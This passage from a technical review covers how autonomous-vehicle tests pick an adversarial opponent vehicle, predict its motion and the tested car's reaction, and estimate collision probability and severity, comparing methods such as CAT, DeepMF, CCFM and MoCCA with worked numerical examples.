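Feng and colleagues rank the vehicles in their 2021 highway simulation by an estimate of crash probability. At each one-second step, a surrounding vehicle has 33 possible moves: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. For each move, they multiply the *exposure*, which is how often drivers in that position make the move in recorded data, by the *challenge*, which is the probability that the move leads to a crash with the tested car. The vehicle's *criticality* is the sum of these products over all 33 moves.

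The vehicle with the highest criticality becomes the *principal other vehicle* if its criticality exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. Only this vehicle's behaviour changes, while the others drive as in the recorded data. If no vehicle exceeds the threshold, they all drive as in the recorded data for that second. In tests of two driving programs, the researchers changed about six moves per mile, less than 2 percent of nearby vehicles' moves.

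If each future in the example counts as one move, A's criticality is 0.0015 and B's is 0.00059, so A becomes the principal other vehicle. The Bayes formula adds up these terms for each opponent. Because criticality is a sum, it does not depend on how finely a model divides up the moves, unlike the score of the single best motion.

Feng and colleagues treat the tested car's software as unknown, so they calculate the challenge using a stand-in made of the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-change rule. For one car following another, they train a program with a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so that the expected reward equals the crash probability. The training took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations they look one step ahead. For example, if a neighbouring vehicle can accelerate or move right, and the tested car can move left, move right or stay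 in its lane, there are six combinations. Only two of them put one car behind the other in the same lane. The challenge is the average of the crash probabilities in all six, weighted by how likely each combination is.

The method depends heavily on its data. The recordings cover dry highways in daylight and contain about 14,000 lane changes. A move that no recorded driver made in a given position has an exposure of zero, so its criticality is zero however dangerous it would be. The stand-in may also be better or worse than the tested car at handling cut-ins, in which case the method may choose the wrong vehicle. A poor choice is less serious when measuring a crash rate, because Feng and colleagues weight each result afterwards, so the test needs more runs but the rate is not biased.

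### Hand-written rules

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, choose the opponent without any training. CCFM generates crash scenarios, and twice a second it scores every combination of a surrounding vehicle and one of four collision types: rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Reachability is exp(−d²/50²), where d is the distance to the tested car in metres.
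- Geometry measures how closely the two vehicles' headings and positions match a typical pose for that type of collision.
- Legality comes from a table, filled in by hand, of how well each collision type fits the road layout. A side collision at an intersection gets 0.95, and a head-on collision in the same lane gets 0.05.

The selector picks the combination of vehicle and collision type with the highest score, unless the user chooses another. The rules are easy to inspect, but they contain no estimate of how often drivers make a dangerous move or how well the tested car would cope with it. If B is 20 metres ahead and A is exactly alongside, 3.5 metres away, B's best score is 0.80 and A's is 0.75, so the selector picks B, even though A causes more crashes.

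A car 20 metres behind the tested car would score 0.93, well above B at the same distance ahead, because the geometry rule favours vehicles heading towards the tested car. This may partly explain why half of CCFM's collisions struck the rear of the tested car, compared with 10 to 27 percent for three other methods. We often learn more from such crashes about the driver behind than about the software under test. Because the score averages its factors, a car 200 metres behind in the same lane still scores 0.65, although its reachability is practically zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the factors, so a zero in any of them removes the vehicle.

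Using the selector led to a collision in 46.4 percent of scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. When Li and colleagues fixed the collision type in advance, CCFM's rate was 40.0 percent with cut-ins and between 28 and 31 percent with the other types. Matching the collision type to the scene therefore helps. The experiment does not show how much choosing the vehicle well helps, because it does not compare the selector's choice with a random or nearest vehicle.

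### Is one opponent enough?

Feng and colleagues justify using one principal vehicle at a time by noting that crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 percent of US traffic deaths in 2018. Counts of fatal crashes from FMCSA, the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, are consistent with this. In 2017, 57.0 percent of fatal crashes involved one vehicle and 35.5 percent involved two, for a total of 92.5 percent. In 2018, the one-vehicle share was 56.8 percent. The small difference between the two sources is unsurprising because FMCSA counts crashes and Feng and colleagues count deaths.

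The figure is right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that one opposing vehicle is enough, because more than half of these crashes involved no second vehicle. Among the fatal crashes of 2017 that involved at least two vehicles, about 17 percent involved three or more. The share is higher for large trucks. According to FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022*, 21 percent of fatal truck crashes involved one vehicle and 62 percent involved two, so about a fifth of those with at least two vehicles involved three or more.

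Fatal crashes also differ in type from ordinary ones. According to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*, collisions with fixed objects or pedestrians and crashes without a collision, such as rollovers, together make up 55 percent of fatal crashes but at most 25 percent of all crashes. A tester who counts every contact, however slight, will therefore find a larger share of crashes between vehicles than the fatal figures suggest.

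FMCSA's "one vehicle" group includes crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist. Pedestrians made up 17 percent of US traffic deaths in 2018 and cyclists 2 percent. By 2024 the shares were 18 and 3 percent, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). CAT, DeepMF, CCFM and the 2021 highway simulation all choose their opponents from vehicles only, so none of them would test the car against pedestrians or cyclists, who account for about a fifth of the deaths. Zhang and colleagues list this among CAT's limitations and note that fixing it would take a different motion-forecasting model. Even then, no method that selects from the current state could choose a pedestrian hidden from the sensors by a parked van, because that state does not include her.

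The vehicle that starts a chain reaction may never touch the tested car. If the tested car is following B and a car ahead of B brakes hard, B has to brake hard too, and the tested car may run into B. Feng and colleagues define challenge as the chance of a crash between the tested car and the vehicle making the move, so this collision would not count toward the challenge of the first car's braking.

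Choosing a new opponent every second can produce some crashes that a method with the same opponent throughout a run could not. In one such crash that Feng and colleagues describe, two vehicles moved over towards the tested car one after the other, and the car then ran into the back of a vehicle cutting in. In another, the car changed lanes to avoid one vehicle that cut in, then hit a second that also cut in.

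In the five-future example, a tester who considers only A gets a collision probability of 0.0015 instead of 0.00209 and so misses 28 percent of the risk. In the 2021 simulation, B would still drive like the recorded drivers, and about one run in 1,700 would end in a crash with B. In CAT, the vehicles that are not attacking only manoeuvre to avoid hitting each other, so B's sudden braking would probably never appear. The tester can repeat the test with B as the opponent and add the two probabilities or, if A and B may act together, combine them with learned weights, as Corso and colleagues do. Skipping the second test misses a larger share of the risk as the car improves. Once engineers have fixed its handling of cut-ins, all the remaining crashes involve B, and a tester who attacks only with A will find none of them.

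## Predicting the opponent's motion and the tested car's reaction

Once a tester has chosen A as the opponent, the formula still requires the traffic prior, P(o | X), for A's motion and the reaction model, P(r | o, X), for the tested car's response. CAT and DeepMF both take the prior from DenseTNT, a program that won Waymo's 2021 motion-prediction challenge, but they estimate the reaction differently.

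### From a snapshot to 32 paths

DenseTNT first predicts where a vehicle will be at the end of the eight-second horizon, then predicts the route to that position. Researchers call the end position the *goal*, although it does not mean the driver's destination.

According to Sun and colleagues, who built M2I on the same program, the input is the map and the recent motion of nearby vehicles, coded as short line segments. M2I adds an image in which each pixel covers one square metre. A network uses these inputs to score the nearby lanes by how likely the vehicle is to follow them. It then estimates a probability for each of many closely spaced goals, producing a heatmap of possible end positions.

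The program makes a short list of goals by selecting the most probable one, discarding the others close to it, and repeating this with those that remain. For CAT, Zhang and colleagues set the length of the list at 32 and the discard distance at 7.2, presumably in metres. The program then predicts one path to each selected goal. Each path gives the opponent's position and heading at every time step and has the same probability as its goal.

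This probability is for a single point on the heatmap, but the path represents a neighbourhood of points. Suppose that A's hard cut-in has a probability of 0.005, spread evenly over 50 neighbouring goals. The selected goal then has a probability of only 0.0001. A motion with a more predictable end, such as stopping behind a queue, has nearly all of its probability in one or two points, so it scores far too high by comparison. Adding the probabilities of the discarded neighbours to the selected goal would correct this, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention doing so.

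Predicting one path per goal also merges motions that end in the same place. Because a lane change hardly alters the distance travelled, A may be at nearly the same spot after eight seconds whether it moves over abruptly in second 2 or smoothly in second 5. The program then predicts one path for both, probably one like the more common, gentle lane change. In the five-future example, a tester would assign A's entire cut-in probability of 0.03 to the gentle cut-in, which has a crash chance of 0.02, and the estimated collision probability would fall from 0.00209 to 0.00119.

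### Motions that get no candidate

The list omits some dangerous motions. Suppose A's normal driving leads to 20 distinguishable goals, each with a probability of about 5 percent, because A may drive a little faster or slower or leave at an exit. The gentle cut-in has a probability of 2.5 percent and the hard cut-in 0.5 percent. A list of the six most probable paths then contains only normal driving, and the estimated chance of a crash with A is zero. A list of 32 has room for both cut-ins. Later steps only score the paths on the list, so they cannot correct an omission.

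Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, attribute their baseline's poor results to this effect. Their predictor keeps the six most likely motions of each vehicle. At every step, the baseline picks the vehicle and motion that would come closest to a typical crash position relative to the tested car. In three sets of 1,000 simulated highway runs, one for each type of collision, only 1.7 to 4.5 percent of runs ended in a crash. Their own method, CRAG, which adjusts the predictor until its output resembles known crashes, reached 7.9 to 20 percent. The explanation is plausible, but Lu and colleagues did not run the baseline with a longer list, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the short list from that of the adjustment.

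CAT's results suggest that 32 paths are often enough to find some collision. With the replay planner, CAT caused a crash in 91 of 100 scenes, so at least one of the 32 paths must have crossed the recorded one in each of those scenes. However, the dataset marks the opponent in these scenes as interacting with the recorded car, and the result does not show that the 32 paths included the most probable dangerous motion.

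Predictors with better scores will not necessarily close the gap, because the usual scores give little weight to rare motions. One common score, the miss rate, is the share of cases in which none of six predictions comes close to what the vehicles did. Leaving out a motion that occurs once in 200 cases raises a predictor's miss rate by at most half a percentage point. Even ordinary driving is hard to predict. In 2022, the predictor M2I had a miss rate of 55 percent for pairs of interacting vehicles over eight seconds.

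Predictors have improved quickly since then, but the benchmarks behind this progress are too idealised, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025). They usually supply perfect information about where everyone is, and they score the predictions without running the car that depends on them. Many models also do much worse on roads and behaviour that differ from their training data. A deliberate attack is an example of such behaviour.

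When a car drives by following its own predictions, small errors carry it into positions that no recorded driver was in, which makes its next prediction worse. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) let the model drive for two seconds at a time in simulation and train it to return to the recorded path from wherever it ends up. This cut collisions by up to 27.0 percent on nuScenes and up to 79.5 percent at busy intersections in the DeepScenario dataset, compared with training on recordings alone. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths in the tests, so the gain reflects the car's recovery from its own errors more than its response to an attacker.

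### Two ways to estimate the reaction

For DeepMF, Li and colleagues predict the tested car's motion with a second copy of DenseTNT that takes the opponent's path as an extra input. They add the path's coordinates to the line segments and draw the path in additional layers of the image. The program repeats the prediction for each of the opponent's candidate paths, so each path has its own set of possible reactions and their probabilities.

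M2I, which has a similar design, trained its predictor of the reacting vehicle with the other vehicle's true recorded path. The miss rate for reacting vehicles was 23 percent without any information about the other vehicle's future, 12 percent with its true path, and 25 percent with its best predicted path. In a test, the opponent follows the path that the tester chose, which is closer to the 12 percent case, but few recorded drivers had to respond to such a path.

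DeepMF's predictor learns from recorded drivers, not from the software under test. It estimates what a typical human driver would do, so from the same snapshot it predicts the same reactions for a careful planner and a reckless one. The planner affects the estimate only when DeepMF replans, because by then the planner's earlier actions are part of the current state.

CAT generates attacks while a driving policy is still learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a policy behaves too differently from the drivers in the dataset, so they avoid a reaction model trained on logs. Instead, CAT stores the tested car's last five runs in each scene and weights each run by the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to its actions. It then checks all 32 of the opponent's paths against all five runs.

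The stored runs record the tested car's own driving, but not its reactions to the path that CAT is scoring. CAT uses the same five runs for every candidate, so in practice it replaces P(r | o, X) with an estimate of the car's recent behaviour. Suppose that in the last run A cut in hard, and the tested car braked and fell back 15 metres. Against that stored run, the hard cut-in looks harmless, so CAT may instead choose a path that hits the position 15 metres back. The tested car then has no reason to brake, and A misses it. Using several stored runs with different responses makes this mistake less likely.

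The weights may undo part of this benefit. At ten steps a second, the weight of an eight-second run is a product of 80 factors. If the policy gives its actions a 10 percent lower probability at each step in one run than in another, the first run's weight is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1/4,600, of the second's. A single run can then determine almost the entire score. The pseudocode also does not rescale the weights to sum to 1, so the scores are not collision probabilities, although the ranking of the opponent's paths is unaffected.

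### The comparison with M2I

Zhang and colleagues tested their choice by turning M2I into an attacker that has the same three factors as CAT but takes the tested car's reaction from a predictor trained on logs. The table shows the share of 100 scenes that ended in a crash, with unchanged traffic for comparison.

| Planner | Unchanged traffic | M2I-based attack | CAT, one stored run | CAT, five stored runs |
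|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0% | 47% | 91% | 91% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 34% | 41% | 71% | 86% |
| Learned policy | 14% | 19% | 62% | 69% |

Against the two planners that can react, the M2I-based attack raised the crash rate by only 7 and 5 percentage points compared with unchanged traffic. With 100 scenes, these differences could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that M2I predicts the tested car's behaviour poorly, especially when a learned policy is driving.

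The difference between human and software driving cannot explain M2I's failures with the replay planner, which repeats what a human driver did. CAT still leads M2I by 44 points with that planner, compared with 45 for the Intelligent Driver Model and 50 for the learned policy. Most of the advantage therefore probably comes from having the car's actual path instead of an eight-second prediction of it. The replay planner follows the same path every time, so one stored run is exactly right and five do no better. M2I wrongly predicts that the replayed car will respond to the attack.

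DeepMF's results also show that a reaction model trained on logs can work. When DeepMF planned the whole attack once at the start, as CAT does, it caused a crash in 88 percent of scenes with the replay planner and 84 percent with the Intelligent Driver Model, close to CAT's 91 and 86 percent. The experiments used different scenes and chose the opponent differently, so they do not show which reaction model is better. Li and colleagues did not test DeepMF against a learned policy, the planner M2I did worst against.

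CAT needs at least one earlier run of the same scene, so it cannot score a situation that has just arisen. DeepMF can replan during a run because its predictor needs only the current state.

### Why logs make drivers look too cooperative

Training on logs is also a drawback for DeepMF's approach because drivers mostly cut in where someone has made room, as in the example of the 1,000 recorded merges. A model that predicts the tested car's motion from the cut-in will therefore tend to predict that the car will yield.

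*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) defined the task of predicting one road user's motion from another's future path, which has been standard since. It aimed to help a car's planner predict what another driver would do if the car took a certain action. The crossing simulation by Tang and colleagues showed how such a prediction can miss a collision.

The bias is hard to notice because it improves the usual accuracy scores. Drivers in recordings responded to one another, so the later part of one driver's path contains clues about what the other did earlier. A model that uses these clues predicts the recordings better, but the clues are false in a simulated attack.

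Tang and colleagues therefore tested for the leak with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They split the robot car's six-second future path into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other road users over the first two seconds. If later events cannot affect earlier ones in the model, only the first part can improve this prediction. In Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, the second and third parts each contributed about a third as much as the first.

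The cause was one input channel that carried a summary of the entire future path. When Tang and colleagues blocked it, the contributions of the later parts fell to almost zero, and some of the apparent accuracy disappeared too. Knowing the robot car's path had improved the model's score, which measures how much probability it gives to the opponent's true path, by 13.4 percent. With the channel blocked, the improvement was only 4.8 percent. A benchmark using that score would therefore have ranked the biased model above the corrected one.

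Each of the later parts reduced the average position error by only half a centimetre. But the average covers all the traffic in nuScenes, and the leak matters mainly when vehicles interact closely, which is also when most collisions between them happen.

DeepMF's reaction model allows the same kind of leak, since it takes in the opponent's whole eight-second path before it predicts any of the tested car's motion. Li and colleagues report no test for a leak. Replanning every second limits the effect, because the simulator then runs the real planner and the next prediction starts from what the planner did. However, each new prediction still uses the opponent's next eight seconds of motion as input.

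Later predictors remove the leak by design. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) treats driving somewhat like a language, with a vocabulary of 169 small movements. Every half second, the model draws a movement for each vehicle based on what all the vehicles have done so far. It treats the vehicles as independent within each half second because a driver needs at least that long to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. To estimate a reaction, one can fix a vehicle's movements in advance and let the model draw the others step by step, so no vehicle can respond to a movement before it happens. Planning researchers call this property *causal consistency*. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) uses the term to mean that nothing after a given stage may affect predictions up to that stage.

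A model that respects the order of events can still predict the wrong reactions. Seff and colleagues do not claim that MotionLM learns causes, because recordings alone cannot identify them when something unrecorded influences both drivers. If one driver waves another in, the log may show only a cut-in and a driver who calmly makes room. Cut-ins without a gap are also rare in the logs, so even a causally consistent model has few examples of what happens next. Tang and colleagues recommend pairing such a model with a detector that flags paths that differ too much from the training data. An attack is likely to trigger the detector often.

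Researchers are still working on how to test for the right kind of response. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that combine vision and language, includes an example in which a car is turning left at about four metres per second. The model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, first for the scene as it stands and then assuming a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk in the car's way. This is the same problem as estimating P(r | o, X) for an opponent that the tester controls.

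### How much the reaction estimate matters

In the five-future example, the tested car crashes in 20 percent of A's hard cut-ins. A tester who runs the actual planner against unannounced hard cut-ins might instead find a crash chance of 40 percent. A model trained on logs, in which most drivers had left a gap, might give 5 percent. The table shows the effect of each figure if nothing else changes.

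| Crash chance of A's hard cut-in | Collision probability | Hard cut-in's share of crashes | Highest-scoring motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00134 | 19% | A's gentle cut-in and B's hard braking, tied |
| 0.2 | 0.00209 | 48% | A's hard cut-in |
| 0.4 | 0.00309 | 65% | A's hard cut-in |

Raising the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the collision probability by almost half. The hard cut-in already ranked first, so the order of motions within the scene stays the same, but the order of scenes can change. A scene with a collision probability of 0.0025 is more dangerous than this one under the estimate of 0.2 and less dangerous under 0.4. The low estimate of 0.05 also changes the order within the scene. A tester who relies on it would attack with a gentle cut-in or with B's braking and leave out the hard cut-in, which causes most of the crashes.

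As with the merges, the figure of 0.00309 applies to real roads only if A's hard cut-ins, which have a frequency of 0.005, also come without warning there.

If the simulator can run the planner, a tester does not have to predict the reaction. CAT took 0.66 seconds per scene with one stored run and 3.34 seconds with five, so each additional run takes about 0.67 seconds. At that rate, running the planner against all 32 candidate paths would take around 21 seconds per scene. That is slow for training a policy over many thousands of scenes, but practical for testing a finished one on a few hundred. If the planner's behaviour varies from run to run, the tester needs several runs per path, which takes proportionally longer.

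## Deciding whether two predicted motions collide

The last factor in the formula is the collision likelihood, P(C | o, r, X). For two exact paths, geometry determines whether it is 0 or 1. Real predictions are inexact, so the tester also has to allow for positions near the predicted ones.

### Overlap at the same moment

CAT and DeepMF represent each vehicle by its *bounding box*, a rectangle as long and as wide as the vehicle. At each time step up to the horizon, the program places the two rectangles at the vehicles' predicted positions and checks whether they overlap. It compares positions only at the same step because two cars can safely drive over the same spot five seconds apart.

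The program can miss brief contacts between time steps. Suppose two cars, each 5 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, cross at right angles at 15 metres per second. If they reach the crossing point together, their rectangles overlap for 0.48 seconds, because the predicted motions continue as if the cars could pass through each other. If one car arrives 0.4 seconds later, only their corners meet and the overlap lasts 0.08 seconds. A program that checks ten times a second may miss this shorter overlap, and one that checks twice a second may miss even the longer one. *Severity Estimation for Risk-based Motion Planning* (Müller, 2023) also tests the positions between steps to avoid this.

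DeepMF scores a pair of paths 1 if they overlap and 0 otherwise. How much a single check matters depends on whether the program sums over the colliding reactions, as in DeepMF's pseudocode, or picks the single best pair, as in its text. In the earlier example, A's hard cut-in led to a crash for four late reactions and B's hard braking for only one. If a small error in a path turns one of A's four collisions into a miss, A's sum falls from 0.001 to 0.00075 and A still ranks first. If the error removes B's only collision, the single-pair rule switches from B to A. Summing is therefore less sensitive to errors in paths that barely overlap.

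### CAT's discount for late collisions

Zhang and colleagues score a colliding pair of motions 0.99ᵏ instead of 1, where k is the step at which the vehicles first touch. A collision at step 30, three seconds ahead, scores 0.74, and one at step 80, the end of the horizon, scores 0.45. They describe the factor as a heuristic to account for the traffic model's growing uncertainty.

With this factor, the score can rank paths but is no longer a probability. Uncertainty can turn a predicted miss into a hit as well as the reverse, but CAT scores every predicted miss as zero. The factor can therefore only lower the total. If every crash in the five-future example happened at step 50, the factor would reduce the collision probability of 0.00209 to a score of 0.00126. The score also depends on the length of the time step. Using twenty steps a second would lower the factor for a collision eight seconds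 ahead from 0.45 to 0.20.

The factor affects the choice of attack only when crash times differ. A path that collides at step 30 is preferred to one that collides at step 80 unless the later one is at least 1.65 times as probable. This may be useful because an early collision leaves the tested car less time to depart from the path the program assumed.

### Uncertain positions

Suppose car A drives alongside the tested car with a predicted gap of 1 metre. The sideways prediction error follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A plain overlap check gives a collision probability of 0. But A has a 0.023 probability of being at least 1 metre (two standard deviations) closer than predicted, in which case the cars touch.

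In general, the tester integrates the probability density p of the opponent's position relative to the tested car over the region D of relative positions in which the two vehicles overlap:

P(overlap) = ∫ p(x) dx over D

For two parallel cars, D is a rectangle as long as their combined lengths and as wide as their combined widths. If the errors along and across the road are independent, the integral is a product of two simpler terms, as Müller shows:

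P(overlap) = [Φ((L − a)/σ₁) − Φ((−L − a)/σ₁)] · [Φ((W − b)/σ₂) − Φ((−W − b)/σ₂)]

L and W are half the cars' combined length and width. The predicted distance between the cars' centres is a along the road and b across it, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. For two cars, each 5 by 2.2 metres, exactly alongside each other, L is 5, W is 2.2, a is 0 and b is 3.2. The first bracket is practically 1 and the second is Φ(−2) = 0.023.

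Uncertainty about the opponent's heading makes this harder, because the shape of D changes as the opponent turns. According to *MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026), the exact calculation then requires a demanding three-dimensional integral, so researchers use approximations.

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws thousands of possible positions and headings and counts how many produce an overlap. It can handle any shape, but small probabilities need many samples. With 10,000 samples and a true probability of 0.023, the typical error is about 7 percent of the true value. If the true probability is 0.0001, the same number of samples produces only one overlap on average.

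Replacing each car with a circle around it is faster, because a circle's orientation doesn't matter. But the circle around a car of 5 by 2.2 metres extends 1.63 metres beyond each side. In the example with the 1-metre gap, the two circles already overlap at the predicted positions, so the estimate is close to 1 instead of 0.023.

*Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) covers each car with a row of smaller overlapping circles. The circles enclose the whole rectangle, so the method never underestimates the probability. Kern and Birkner's MoCCA goes back to a single circle per car, but the circle is smaller and can slide along the car's centre line. MoCCA places the two circles where the centre lines are closest and integrates the Gaussian over the positions in which the circles touch.

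Kern and Birkner timed all four methods on the same computer. The table also shows how far the circles extend beyond a car measuring 5 by 2.2 metres.

| Method | Mean time per estimate | Excess at each side | Excess at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random samples | 13.5 ms | none | none |
| Several circles per car | 0.601 ms | 0.28 m | 0.55 m |
| MoCCA | 0.045 ms | 0.46 m | 0.45 m |
| One circle around each car | 0.038 ms | 1.63 m | 0.23 m |

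MoCCA is about 300 times faster than sampling, but it can overestimate or underestimate the probability of a collision. In one test, a car passed another with a gap of 1.1 metres, a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and an almost certain heading. Sampling gave a collision probability of 0.023, and MoCCA gave 0.325, fourteen times as much. MoCCA can underestimate because the small circle leaves part of the car uncovered. When the standard deviation of the heading was 0.5 radians (29 degrees), the probability of a contact that the circles would miss could be as high as 49.6 percent.

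Kern and Birkner propose a safety margin that reduces this to 0.3 percent. By their formula, the margin for these cars is 15 centimetres if the heading has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, but 41 metres at 0.5 radians. The margin is therefore practical only when the heading is well known. A planner designed to keep its distance can tolerate overestimates, but in a search for test cases, overestimates would push harmless close passes up the ranking.

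*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) replaces the opponent with five points, its four corners and its centre. The method finds the probability that each point lies inside the tested car and combines the five probabilities as if they were independent, although the points belong to one rigid vehicle. If the opponent is a short car alongside, each of its two near corners has a probability of 0.023 of lying inside the tested car, and the combined estimate is 0.045, about twice the correct value. The method can also miss contacts, such as when the tested car hits the middle of another car's side, because none of the five points is inside the tested car at first.

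The time per estimate matters in a search. CAT compares 32 opponent paths with five stored runs over 80 steps, or 12,800 pairs of positions per scene. Estimating a collision probability for each pair would take about 0.6 seconds with MoCCA, 8 seconds with several circles and almost three minutes with random sampling. A quick check of whether the vehicles are close to each other would eliminate many pairs. Methods that estimate the collision probability directly from the current state avoid comparing pairs.

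Testers also have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If 32 candidate paths already represent A's possible actions, the Gaussian around each path should cover only the remaining error. In a scripted attack, the simulator puts the opponent exactly where the tester wants it, so only the tested car's position is uncertain.

### One instant or the whole horizon

The approximations above give the chance of overlap at one moment, but the formula uses the chance of contact at any time up to the horizon. Suppose A stays alongside for one second, or ten steps, and the chance of overlap is 0.023 at each step. If A's error is the same at every step, for example because A drives a little closer than predicted throughout, the cars overlap at all ten steps or at none, and the chance of a collision is 0.023. If the errors are independent from step to step, the chance is 1 − 0.977¹⁰ = 0.21.

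Real errors fall between these two cases, probably nearer the first, because a car cannot jump half a metre sideways every tenth of a second. The independence assumption also makes the result depend on the step length. Dividing the same second into twenty steps gives 0.37, and the result approaches 1 as the steps get shorter.

Müller discusses three common shortcuts for combining collision probabilities over time. Taking the highest value works when predictions are precise but underestimates the risk when it is spread over many moments. Adding the values counts the same collision repeatedly. Treating the time steps as independent also overestimates the risk, for example when two vehicles stand still and the sensors are noisy.

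The correct calculation follows only the futures that have not yet ended in a collision. If pₖ is the chance of overlap at step k among those futures, the probability Sₖ of getting through step k is:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ · (1 − pₖ)

With the constant error, p₁ is 0.023. The program then removes the futures in which A was too close, so p₂ to p₁₀ are all zero and the total stays at 0.023. Müller removes them by cutting the collided part out of the Gaussian at each step and fitting a new Gaussian, or sometimes two, to the rest. Two are useful at an intersection, where the collision-free futures split into those in which the car goes first and those in which it yields.

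### Survival analysis and event rates

Many programs skip the cutting and use *survival analysis*, a branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. In the Risk Spot Detector, Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023), in *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, divide the overlap value at each future moment by the length of the time step. This gives a collision rate λ(s) per second, where s is the time ahead. The probability that nothing has happened by time s, and the total risk R, are then:

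S(s) = exp(−∫ (λ(u) + 1/τ) du), from 0 to s

R = ∫ λ(s) · S(s) ds, from 0 to the horizon

The *escape rate*, 1/τ, represents the chance that someone brakes or steers out of danger, so distant hazards count for less.

Because of the survival factor S, R cannot exceed 1, and a crash that could happen only after an earlier one adds little to R. But S does not account for errors that persist. In the example with the 1-metre gap, λ is 0.23 per second. Without an escape rate, R is 1 − exp(−0.23) = 0.21, which is the result for independent errors.

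Puphal and colleagues also measure overlap differently. They multiply the two vehicles' position densities and integrate the product, which gives a density, not a probability. With their fitted width, two cars predicted at the same point in a lane would score 0.42 instead of 1, so R is better read as a risk score. It worked well as a warning signal in earlier tests, crossing a threshold of 0.7 at least 1.1 seconds before a crash, compared with 0.8 seconds for the Gaussian overlap alone. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) uses the same two steps, Gaussian overlap and a survival function, to find risky moments in recorded traffic.

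Puphal and colleagues set τ to 3 seconds, so the escape rate alone reduces the weight of a collision eight seconds ahead to 7 percent. CAT's factor of 0.99 per step has the same mathematical form, but with a τ of about 10 seconds, so it reduces the same collision's weight to 45 percent. The escape rate stands in for evasive action, so including it in a formula that already models reactions would partly count the tested car's braking twice.

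Müller compared his own rate model, which has no escape rate, with the cutting method and a simulation of 10,000 random futures. In one scene, the tested car passed a standing car and then a standing truck. The rate model overestimated the danger from the truck, because in many of the futures where the tested car would have hit the truck, it had already hit the standing car.

Another test varied the speed of a car passing a stationary one and the sideways distance between them. In simulation, higher speeds made a collision more likely at small sideways distances, but less likely at larger ones because the cars spent less time side by side. In the rate model, the collision probability fell as speed increased at every distance, so a planner relying on that model might accelerate towards a car in its path. The cutting method's estimates closely matched the simulation, except for a jump where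 the method switches from one Gaussian to two.

### How bad the collision would be

The collision probability treats a scraped mirror and a fatal crash the same. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk as the expected severity of a collision, so they multiply the probability density of each colliding position by a severity before integrating. They cover each vehicle with circles, so that each pair of touching circles corresponds to a type of impact, such as front to side. Each pair's severity depends on the vehicles' masses and speeds and on a weight for the place of impact. With three circles per car, the weight is 20 for a front hitting a middle, 5 for front to front and 1 for everything else. If several pairs touch at once, they average the severities.

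With three circles per car, estimating the risk took 0.430 milliseconds, compared with 0.422 for the probability alone. In the tests, a car drove at 50 kilometres an hour into the side of the stationary tested car, and the risk peaked at 121,000 for an impact at the middle, 107,000 at the front and 69,000 at the rear. This order largely reflects the weights that Tolksdorf and colleagues chose.

Tolksdorf and colleagues use a questionable formula for crash energy. They add the squares of the two vehicles' speeds for a head-on crash and subtract them for a rear-end crash, but the energy available to deform the vehicles depends on the square of their closing speed. For two 1,000-kilogram cars at 15 and 5 metres per second, their formula gives 62.5 kilojoules head-on and 50 from behind, before weighting. The closing speeds are 20 and 10 metres per second, so the correct values are 100 and 25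 kilojoules. The formula therefore gives similar values for two crashes whose energies differ by a factor of four.

Crash severity can change which attack a tester should choose. Suppose all cars in the five-future example weigh 1,500 kilograms, A's hard cut-in leads to a sideswipe with a closing speed of 3 metres per second, and the tested car runs into the braking B at 10 metres per second. The sideswipe has an energy of about 3.4 kilojoules and the rear-end crash 37.5 kilojoules. Multiplying these energies by the crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005 gives expected crash energies of 3.4 and 19 joules. B's braking is therefore the more important test, even though the hard cut-in is the most probable crash.

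How badly occupants are hurt depends on the vehicles' masses as well as the energy of the collision. When a one-tonne car hits a ten-tonne truck, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the truck's. Müller therefore uses conservation of momentum to calculate each vehicle's motion after the impact, and from that the probable injuries of its occupants. His model can also include subsequent crashes. In simulations, a planner that used the model overtook much more slowly when one vehicle was far heavier than the other.

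## Estimating collision probability directly from the current state

CAT and DeepMF list whole motions of the opponent and the tested car, then check pairs of them for contact. The list can omit dangerous motions, and each added motion means more contact checks. Testers can avoid listing motions by estimating, for each traffic state s, the probability v(s) that a run in that state will end in a failure, such as a collision. Corso and colleagues use v(s) to choose disturbances one step at a time. If s is the current state and only collisions within the horizon count as failures, v(s) is the collision probability.

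### Working backwards from a crash

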